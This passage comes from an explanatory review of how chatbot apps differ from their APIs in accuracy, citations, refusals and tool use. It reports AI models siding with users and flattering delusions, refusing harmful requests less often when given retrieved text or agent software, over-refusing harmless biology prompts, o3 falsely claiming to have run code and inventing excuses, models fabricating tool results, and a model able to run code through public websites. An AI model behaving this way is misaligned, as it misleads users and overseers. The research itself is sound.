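| BBQ | Resisting stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
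| AITA | Resisting the urge to side with the user | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

The gap was by far the largest on AITA, which tests whether a model sides with whoever is asking, not whether it is factually accurate. Its questions come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item has two versions, one in which the person asking was in the right and one in which the roles are reversed. A model fails if it sides with the person asking in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these items through the API but only 44.2% in the app. The average gap across all nine tests is 3.4 points, or about 2.3 without AITA.

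Web search can't explain the gaps for ChatGPT and Claude because it was off. A tester who compares a tool-free API with an ordinary app and attributes the whole difference to search will therefore misjudge its effect. On factual questions, search would have to make up for the app's lower starting point before producing any visible gain.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher in the app than in the API on three of the nine tests, including BBQ, where it got 93.9% in the app and 91.5% in the API. Encarnación and colleagues found that a model of the same name scored lower on BBQ in the app. They used a different sample of questions and a signed-out app, whereas Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. Scores in the two studies were also more than ten points apart on average, so the questions can't have been equally hard. It is therefore unclear whether using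 the app instead of the API raises or lowers this model's score on BBQ.

The rank correlation averaged 0.52, so API rankings only partly carried over to the apps. It was low mainly where the systems had nearly the same score. On MMLU, all scored about 92% to 96%, and a small change could reorder them. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the order hardly changed. Two API runs would probably also rank the systems differently on MMLU, so the apps don't explain all of the reordering. Some reversals were large, however. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but was slightly behind it in the apps.

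Wang and colleagues liken the gap between app and API to downgrading by a full model version. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction, about as much as GPT-5.4 Thinking differed between app and API. But the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine tests, so the comparison gives a sense of the gap's size without showing that using the app undoes a generation of progress.

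The researchers could only match each app to the closest documented API model. If an app was running a different version, part of the gap comes from the model rather than the software around it. They could only ask Gemini not to search, and the app may sometimes have searched anyway. They used only one type of subscription per company. The grading leaves out any AA-Omniscience question that a model declined to answer, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the app or the API declines more often.

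### Which pages the app and the API cite

Citations differ between the app and the API much more than accuracy does. With search on, only 4% of the web addresses and 7% of the websites that GPT-5.3 Instant cited for a question appeared in both, according to Encarnación and colleagues. On one SafetyBench question, the app and the API both gave the correct option, "words of neglect, ridicule, or blame", but the app cited HelpGuide and Psychology Today, while the API cited Netsweeper.

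The app and the API also differed in how often they cited sources, but which one cited more often depended on the benchmark. On BBQ, the app cited at least one source in 46.8% of responses, compared with 32.2% for the API. On SafetyBench, the API did so in 73.9% of responses, compared with 60.6% for the app.

An overlap of 4% needs a baseline, because a model may cite different pages each time even when only the app or only the API is used. To measure one, Pu and colleagues took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and put each to GPT-5.4 Thinking three times in the app and three times through the API, with search on in both. For every pair of responses, they divided the number of pages cited in both by the number of different pages the two cited in total. If each response cites six pages and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/11, or about 9%.

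They applied the same method to the medical content of the responses, this time also testing GPT-5.3 Instant. "Clinical concepts" are conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that the patient hadn't mentioned. "Levels of care" range from self-care at home to calling 911.

| What the responses have in common | Same route | Different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages, GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 10.9% |
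| Cited websites, GPT-5.4 | 38.9% | 29.8% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.3 | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 71.4% |

Two responses from the same route, whether app or API, shared fewer than a fifth of their pages, and changing the route lowered the overlap by another 6.6 points. That effect is real, but an auditor who compared one app response with one API response would attribute to the route a difference that is mostly chance. The pages cited through the API are a poor guide to what an app user will see, but so is a single earlier response from the app. Ordinary variation probably explains much of the 4% figure too, although that figure isn't directly comparable because Encarnación and colleagues pooled the sources from three runs before comparing them.

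The medical content varied less. Overlap in clinical concepts fell by three or four points when the route changed, and the differences in levels of care were small enough to be due to chance. The model seems to give broadly similar advice while citing different pages. But Pu and colleagues didn't judge whether the advice was correct, so their results can't show which route is safer.

Several differences in style and behaviour between the app and the API reversed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of app responses and 54% of API responses, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% and 77% respectively. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were easier to read than the API's and named slightly more clinical concepts, but with GPT-5.4 they were harder to read and named slightly fewer. GPT-5.4 was also using search and extended reasoning, which the GPT-5.3 API requests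 did not include, so the version may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't measure the difference between app and API once and use it to correct results for later models.

Whether the app or the API gives longer responses can depend on what the researcher counts. In the app, GPT-5.4 showed a short introduction about its approach before the answer. App responses averaged 451 words with this introduction and 380 without it, compared with 425 for the API.

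The difference in sources is more systematic for news. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared how ChatGPT's website and the API answered news questions. It found that the website favoured mainstream outlets and publishers with licensing agreements, while the API leaned towards encyclopedias and lesser-known sites. The study covered more than 24,000 answers over five weeks in German-speaking countries, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

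Two newspaper sites owned by Axel Springer, which licenses its content to OpenAI, made up about 13% of the app's references and 2% of the API's. One of them, welt.de, was the app's most cited source but ranked 61st in the API. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of the app's sources and 12.2% of the API's. Encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia made up almost 15% of the API's citations.

These differences are too large and consistent to be ordinary variation. An API audit would have almost entirely missed how prominent a business partner's sites were in the app. The differences don't prove that the licensing deal caused the Springer sites' prominence, because the app also cited public broadcasters far more often, and a general preference for well-known German outlets could produce both results.

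Asking for a broader mix of sources also affected the app and the API differently. The number of sites rose by a factor of 1.9 in the app and 1.4 in the API. The additional sites included politically biased and propaganda outlets, so greater variety did not always improve the information.

### Long conversations about delusions

All these studies used single questions, but people often talk to a chatbot for much longer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the app and the API in 20-turn conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played users who believed in a vaccine conspiracy, showed signs of mania or wanted to develop a pseudo-scientific theory. The researchers tested 14 opening messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message between Kimi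 K2 and the app by hand.

Two assistants graded each of the 1,120 responses for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense in the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app behaved slightly worse than the API.

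An API test would have exaggerated how much the newer model had improved, because the API made the older model look worse and the newer one slightly better. Harmful behaviour in the app was about three times as intense with GPT-4o as with GPT-5, so the ratio in the API must have been around six or higher.

The exact figures are uncertain because each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately. A ratio of 40 probably also means that GPT-4o almost never suggested help through the API, and if so, a few more instances would change the ratio a lot. The overall pattern is more certain because it held when both human graders and a language model graded the same responses.

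Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those from an August test of the same API models, which used the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name in the API had not changed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same.

This change over two months was far larger than the October difference between the GPT-5 app and API. A study that tests the app in one month and the API in another could easily mistake an unannounced update for a difference between the two. Wang and colleagues avoided this by sending both versions of a question at almost the same time. Part of the study by Pu and colleagues is more vulnerable to this error, because they tested ChatGPT's health mode in August 2026 and compared it with responses they had collected in April. OpenAI's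 release notes listed no update to the model in between, but the GPT-5 results show that keeping the same name is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed.

### Can API settings reproduce an app?

So far, nobody has shown a reliable way to give the API the same settings as the app. If a developer could do this, researchers could use the more convenient API and still learn what users see.

Wang and colleagues added circulating copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests for five systems, which gave 45 combinations of system and test. They report that the average absolute difference between the app's score and the API's was 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after. Averaging their 45 individual results gives 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, so the published figures must come from a different calculation. By either calculation, adding the system prompts did not usefully narrow the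 gap.

When the direction of each difference is counted, the system prompts cut the API's average lead over the app across the same 45 results from 3.4 points to 0.5. This does not mean the prompts reproduced the app, because they often lowered the API's scores on tests where that widened the gap. GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag, even though it scored 91.3% in the app. Claude Opus 4.6 also moved away from its app score on AITA, rising from 79.2% to 88.0% when the app scored 68.1%.

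The copied system prompts reproduced the apps' inconsistency better than their scores. Repeated API answers agreed 97.2% of the time without a system prompt and 95.4% with one, close to the apps' 94.8%. The apps' real prompts may differ from the copies, and using them might also bring the API's scores closer to the apps'.

Wang and colleagues also varied the settings that control how random answers are, but this had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons, where GPT-5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points.

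But they tried these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps between app and API were already fairly small. Reasoning might matter more on other benchmarks. On WinoGrande, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% through the API with reasoning, 85.4% through the API without it, and 75.0% in the app. If the app's model reasoned less, that could explain part of the 19-point gap, but even without reasoning, the API score was 10.4 points higher than the app's.

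GPT-5.4 cited noticeably different pages in the app and the API even when Pu and colleagues chose API settings to resemble the app as closely as they could. They set the API to a high level of reasoning, turned on web search and let the model receive a large amount of text from the results.

OpenAI offers API versions of its chat models under names such as "gpt-5-chat-latest". Its documentation describes the ones Kirgis and colleagues used as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but they behaved differently from the app, possibly because ChatGPT can pass a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model. Researchers have no automated way to test this. The app's filters may also differ from the API's, which matters most for refusals. API requests also can't turn on ChatGPT's health mode, though in the test by Pu and colleagues, answers in that mode mentioned much the same clinical concepts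 as ordinary ChatGPT's.

Researchers who want to know how an app behaves therefore have to test the app itself, which is slow. Wang and colleagues wrote software that typed each question into a browser and saved the finished page. It typed the questions because one app turned long pasted questions into file attachments. The team sent no more than 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, a single browser would need about six days without a break to collect the 7,290 app responses for one system. The companies' terms of service may also forbid this kind of automation.

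Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers API access to the same set-up that consumers use. This would also help settle disputes in which a company says an audit tested the wrong version. The access would need to come with a record of every change to the model and its settings, because a result could otherwise be out of date within two months, as happened with GPT-5.

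## Refusals of sensitive requests with and without tools

In many experiments, refusals on grounds of harm or policy changed noticeably when a model gained tools. This is surprising because a model that refuses for these reasons may already know the answer. Search can turn an "I don't know" into an answer by supplying missing facts, but it doesn't make a harmful request harmless.

### Three ways an app can change refusals

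The simplest difference between a chatbot app and the model behind it is the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the one for its Claude app, and the refusals section of the Claude Fable 5.1 version opens by stating that Claude can discuss virtually any topic. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It largely fixed this by changing the app's system prompt, so developers who leave the system prompt empty presumably don't get the fix.

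Filters outside the model can also cause refusals. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work outside it, and later checks for misuse. Filters also act on API requests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent Claude Opus 5 harmless requests that look risky. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so a tester who counted only the model's own refusals would miss about three-quarters of the total. Refusals can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

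Retrieved text changes what the model is responding to. Instead of a bare question, the model receives a question, several passages and usually an instruction to answer from them. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, suspect that this looks more like a summarising task than the requests on which models learned to refuse. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.)

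### Are apps stricter than the API?

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dual Standards* that apps are consistently more restrictive than APIs. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the app and once through the API. Religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender had 20 prompts each, and the other 20 covered topics such as violence and drugs. The prompts ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to plain expressions of hatred.

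For each pair of responses, judges decided which one was more "moderated". This category is much wider than refusal, because it can include a full answer with a content warning. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged them separately. The table shows the number of statements out of 100.

| Verdict | Gemini: people | Gemini: GPT-4o | Gemini: Claude | ChatGPT: people | ChatGPT: GPT-4o | ChatGPT: Claude |
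|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App more moderated | 6 | 18 | 42 | 3 | 18 | 78 |
| API more moderated | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Both equally moderated | 51 | 66 | 39 | 57 | 56 | 8 |
| Neither moderated | 39 | 7 | 13 | 39 | 13 | 9 |

All three judges put the app ahead for both models, but the human margin is only two statements in 100 in each case, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's margins are also weak evidence, because a lead of at least 18 to 9 in either direction would occur about one time in eight if neither route were stricter.

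Only Claude's verdicts showed a large difference, and its verdicts on ChatGPT matched the human ones for just 14% of the statements. Agreement between judges was low throughout, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.04 to 0.28 (0 means two judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree). Much of the disagreement was over answers that combined real information with a caution.

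A small classifier also labelled each response individually. It marked 82% of app responses and 58% of API responses as moderated, but these totals combine opposite results. It marked ChatGPT's responses as moderated more often in the app (86%) than through the API (26%), and Gemini's more often through the API (89%) than in the app (78%).

Response length may be part of the explanation. ChatGPT's responses were about twice as long in the app as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API. For both models, the classifier flagged the longer responses more often, perhaps because they have more room for warnings.

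These results therefore don't show that apps are consistently stricter. Based on the results from Claude and the classifier, ChatGPT's app may well have hedged more than its API, but the human judges saw almost no difference. With only one response per route, the design also can't separate the effect of the route from ordinary variation between tries.

Lipphardt and colleagues also didn't isolate the effect of search, because they used the apps' default settings and didn't compare responses with search on and off. They put their introductory instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message for the app. They included no harmless statements, so their results can't show whether the API or the app adds warnings to everything or reacts to sensitive topics. Encarnación and colleagues did switch search on and off, but they recorded only six refusals, too few to show whether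 search affects them.

### Adding retrieved text to a fixed model

To measure how retrieval affects refusals, researchers have to test a model outside the chatbot app, adding text and changing nothing else. An and colleagues did this with eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a search program found the five most relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia, and the models answered with and without them. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe.

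Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe responses with the paragraphs. The table has results for five of the eleven, including two of the three exceptions.

| Model | No documents | All documents safe | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
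| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect per question, but retrieval returned them for only 5.3% of the questions. As a result, 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses with retrieval came after safe documents. Models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use or added material from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

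Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was bad at using the retrieved text. When it had documents, it also refused 22% of harmless questions, while no other model refused more than 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled harmless questions well and stayed safe on nearly all the harmful ones, so retrieval doesn't have to weaken a model's safeguards.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4o-mini and four small open models refused harmful requests, first alone and then inside software that lets a model search Wikipedia or the web. The figures below are averages of the five models' published refusal rates on two sets of these requests.

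| Set-up | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 96.6% | 84.2% |
| Wikipedia | 79.8% | 63.0% |
| Web, Agno software | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Web, AutoGen software | 83.2% | 60.0% |

On these two sets, nearly all the fall in refusals came with the move from no retrieval to Wikipedia, although the paper reports that safety declines as access widens from Wikipedia to the open web. Similarly, in a separate test with Llama 3.2, one of the small models, a single retrieved document lowered refusals, and more documents made only a little further difference. An and colleagues found that extra documents had a stronger effect.

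Besides the retrieved text, the software's instructions to search, fetch and summarise may also reduce refusals by pushing the model towards completing the task. Yu and colleagues added instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and to check the answer afterwards. On average, this restored between a third and two-thirds of the lost refusals, depending on the software and the set of requests. An app's system prompt could therefore offset a good part of the drop in refusals that comes with search.

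### What the text contains and who decides to search

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026), a partial replication, separates the effect of having any extra text from the effect of what the text contains. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table gives the average share of questions the models answered correctly, so a lower figure is safer.

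| Documents | Harmful questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| On unrelated, harmless topics | 1.7% |
| On the same topic, without the answer | 12.4% |
| Including the answer | 66.2% |

Extra text alone did not consistently make these models less safe. The large increase in unsafe responses came when the documents, all from Wikipedia, contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe, and another model became very slightly less safe.

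This conflicts with the finding that safe documents cause most of the trouble. The studies' definitions of a safe document may explain some of the conflict. An and colleagues called documents safe if automated judges found no harmful answer in them, so some may have held useful fragments that the judges missed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out the document with the answer. The two studies also used different models, and the effect of retrieval varies a lot between models.

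The very low figure for unrelated documents shows why refusals and abstentions need separate counts. The model Phi-4 declined one violent question as harmful when it had no documents, but when it was given documents about gardening, it said only that they didn't mention the subject. The second response is safe, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse if a search found a page containing the answer.

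In both document experiments, software added the text automatically. In the apps, a search usually runs only if the model calls the search tool. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements. The table shows harmful responses to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | No search | Text always added | Model may search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
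| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Letting the Qwen models choose whether to search removed much of the harm, and search did no measurable harm to the largest one. The same choice did not reduce the harm for the Mistral model. Experiments that always add text therefore probably overstate the effect in apps, by an amount that varies by model.

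Training also affects how often a model with search gives harmful responses. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model to answer factual questions with search, its rate of harmful responses rose to 36.3%. When they trained it on safety at the same time, the rate was 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The safer version searched on only 5% of the harmful requests, compared with 69% for the other, so it had partly learned when not to search.

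### Do current models still have the problem?

The models in these experiments are small, old or both. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four newer OpenAI models in October 2026. They ran each model alone and inside five software packages for scientific research, which add instructions, tools and repeated calls to the model. They made 50 harmful chemistry requests three times each and counted a request against the model if any of the three responses was harmful.

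| Model | Average change with the software | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +22.4 points | 0 to +70 |
| GPT-5.5 | +12.8 points | 0 to +46 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +3.6 points | −2 to +18 |
| GPT-6-Luna | −0.8 points | −2 to 0 |

For plain requests, the effect shrank with each newer model and had disappeared by GPT-6-Luna. But the software still weakened GPT-6-Luna's refusals when testers tried to get round them. These packages also do far more than search the web, so the figures aren't estimates for ChatGPT.

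The packages differ in so many ways that Lee and colleagues can't tell which part caused the increases. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) investigates the cause by measuring how strongly a pattern of activity linked to refusal appears inside the model as parts of the context change. The title suggests one possible cause is the description of the available tools, which a model receives even if it never uses them. If so, comparing conversations that used search with those that didn't would miss some of the effect, and detecting it would require a test that removes the tool altogether.

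A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful responses. In one of the comparisons by Lee and colleagues, explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% with no rise in harmful responses. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be evasive or wrong. This makes refusal rates and rates of unsafe responses hard to compare across studies, even when the requests are similar. Automated judging adds to the difficulty, since agreement between the judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* was only moderate, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.66.

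Refusals mostly fell in the retrieval experiments, while Lipphardt and colleagues found, if anything, slightly more caution in apps that can search. Both results could be right, because an app adds its own system prompt and perhaps stricter filters along with search, and these may offset or outweigh the effect of the retrieved text. The app also may not have searched at all for many of the 100 statements.

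### What developers report with tools on

Some of the refusal tests that developers run before releasing a model involve tools. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in the programming tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A single refusal rate would not show this trade-off, because both changes raise it. Both models had tools, so the comparison does not measure how the tools themselves affected refusals.

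Some tests are now so easy that they can't detect a tool's effect. In July 2025, OpenAI reported results for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. It said its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer showed small changes in safety.

Measured rates of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, depend heavily on which requests the tester picks. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, that model's system card gives a rate of 0.04% for harmless requests with rich context. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biology research prompts, the next version, Opus 4.7, refused harmless prompts 92% of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, each asked five times, and they come from a field where companies fear misuse, so a biologist might see a rate like that but few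 other users would.

The same contrast appears within one developer's results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, but refused only 2.3% of ordinary user prompts. Presumably the harmless test requests resembled harmful ones more than everyday prompts do.

The framing of requests can affect refusal rates as much as the choice of requests. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the biology prompts in their original form and 86.7% under one of the alternative framings. That difference is larger than any average effect of retrieval in these studies. An app's system prompt and search results both change the framing of a request, so a refusal rate measured with a bare API prompt may not apply to the app, even if the model is the same.

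### Refusals change without notice

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends models text on social issues and records what they refuse to process. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The system also detected unannounced changes by OpenAI, including one in August 2025 to how GPT-4.1 handled content related to Israel.

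When overall refusal rates are this low, a change in only one topic barely affects the average. Comparisons of refusals with and without search therefore need to report results by topic and run both tests at the same time.

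## Code execution and file reading

There is much less evidence about code execution and file reading than about web search, and most of it comes from the API or from developers' own tests. But app users have these tools too. The programmer Simon Willison noted in June 2026 that every chat in the Claude app has had its own environment for running code since September 2025.

### What running a program fixes

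A language model adds numbers the same way it writes text, by predicting a likely continuation, which usually works for short sums but becomes unreliable as the numbers grow. Models also have trouble counting letters because they receive text in chunks that often span several letters. A program works on the actual digits and letters, so its arithmetic and counting are exact.

However, the computer runs whatever program the model wrote, even if the model set the problem up wrongly. Suppose a user asks how many working days there are from Monday 2 March to Friday 13 March 2026. With no public holidays, the answer is 10. A program that subtracts the first date from the second does the subtraction correctly but returns 11, because it includes the weekend and leaves out one of the end days.

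*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the effects of writing code and running it. Six models attempted 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, geometry and similar subjects. They got 17.2% right when they reasoned in words. Accuracy barely changed, at 17.4%, when they wrote a program and worked out its result without running it, but rose to 48.8% when a computer ran the same programs.

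Executing a program, rather than having the model work through it, adds *c* × *e* − (1 − *c*) × *r* to accuracy. Here *c* is the share of problems for which the program gives the right answer when executed, *e* is how often the model goes wrong when it works through one of these correct programs itself, and *r* is how often it reaches the right answer despite a faulty program. The published results imply that *e* was about 68% and *r* about 3%, which gives a gain of 33.1 − 1.6 = 31.5 percentage points.

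Just over half the programs still failed or gave a wrong answer, which running them couldn't fix. The six models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models presumably write better programs and also calculate better without them, so the gain could be larger or smaller today.

### The same model with and without code

On harder mathematics, the benefit of a code tool varies a lot between models. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, with and without one. It used problems that a program would help to solve but could not solve alone. These are the results for five of the models.

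| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% |

One possible reason for the variation is that the models chose when to run code. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, those written with code had fewer arithmetic mistakes but generally more logical gaps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies. In a typical case, the model used code to test many values, found a pattern and treated it as proved. GPT-5, which judged the solutions, preferred those written without code in only 52.4% of comparisons on average. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from code, it more often preferred the solutions written with it. Fatahi Bayat and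 colleagues' conclusion that access to code consistently weakens reasoning is therefore too strong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has a more recent comparison. In Chartography, the model reads values from specialised charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, it writes code to recreate a machine part from pictures, and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the result overlaps with the original shape. GDP.pdf consists of professional tasks based on long documents, and the score is the share of grading criteria that the answers meet. Each cell gives the score without tools, then with them.

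| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
| BenchCAD | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

Fable 5.1's score on charts doubled with tools. The tools were a computing environment and a function for cropping images, so code execution may not account for the whole gain. Together they let the model enlarge part of a chart and measure it instead of estimating visually. Tools made no difference to Fable 5.1's score on the documents. It already had the files, and perhaps most of its remaining mistakes were in interpreting them.

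Tools also narrowed the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on Chartography, from 13 points to about 3. Someone choosing between the two from a tool-free test would expect a much bigger difference than they would see in an app that runs code.

Many published scores "with tools" combine code and search. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 without tools to the same model with web search, page fetching and code execution. Those two scores don't show how much each tool contributed. Withholding the code tool might not isolate the effect of search either, because Anthropic found in internal testing that a model able to fetch any web address could send its own code to public websites that would run it. The company then restricted the fetching tool to addresses already in the conversation.

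### Tools that the model never used

When a tester takes away the tools a model was trained with, the model may describe running a program it could not have run.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the first detailed account of a chatbot falsely claiming to have run code in April 2025, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Its researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without a code tool. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and said it had used a Python program to check that the number was prime. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake and said the original number was lost.

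Transluce proposed several causes but did not test them. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. Pretending to use a code tool may even have helped on some training problems, because it made the model work through the steps. OpenAI's reasoning models also lose their private reasoning from earlier turns, so a model asked how it got a number may invent an explanation. Transluce found false claims of code use more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models, which suggests that something about how the reasoning models are trained contributes.

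Such claims are especially a problem in tests without tools. "I checked this in Python" is false in an API request without tools but may be true in ChatGPT, where the model can run code. False claims like this don't show up in an accuracy score, because an answer can be right even if the model never ran the check.

The test software can cause some of these fabrications. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports how often 13 models that could call tools invented tool use in runs that ended with a wrong result. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The commercial models had 469 wrong runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. The interface can also change how often a model calls tools.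 Qwen2.5-14B called them in 61% of runs in this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

Models also invent results when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in which a tool call always failed. With instructions like those in real products, 14.1% of responses either gave a value that the tool hadn't supplied or declined with a made-up excuse. The rate was 10.2% with neutral instructions and 24.7% with the default instructions from CrewAI, a popular package for building agents. It fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when an added sentence required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The rate in an app could therefore depend heavily on a line in its hidden system prompt.

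Newer models seem to do this less. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, misrepresented files and tool results less often than earlier Claude models in simulated conversations. It also found that, on the same set of training tasks, final reports clearly contradicted what the model had done in 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1. But these models had tools during training, so the figures don't show how often Mythos 5.1 would invent tool use when it has no tools.

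### How a document reaches the model

An answer about an uploaded document can go wrong whether the model receives the whole text or only the passages that match the question.

Retrieval can miss relevant passages. If a contract states a notice period on page 3 and an exception on page 40 in different words, a search for "notice period" may find only the first. Questions about a whole document, such as which topics it never mentions, are hard to answer from a handful of passages. A passage can also lose its context, so one side's argument in a court case may read like the court's conclusion.

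Giving the model everything avoids these omissions, but the model then has to find the right lines among possibly hundreds of thousands of words and track which document each came from. Very large files may not fit. In the GDP.pdf test, Anthropic cut off the ends of files that exceeded its API's size limit, whereas the test's makers drop such files.

The format in which a model receives a document also affects its accuracy. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about historical bulletins of the US Treasury. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, reported 57.9% for Fable 5 when the model read the pages as images. The two runs probably differed in other ways, but Anthropic says that reading the original PDFs lowers every model's score substantially. App users rarely know whether the model receives an uploaded file as extracted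 text or as images.

### Errors in answers about uploaded documents

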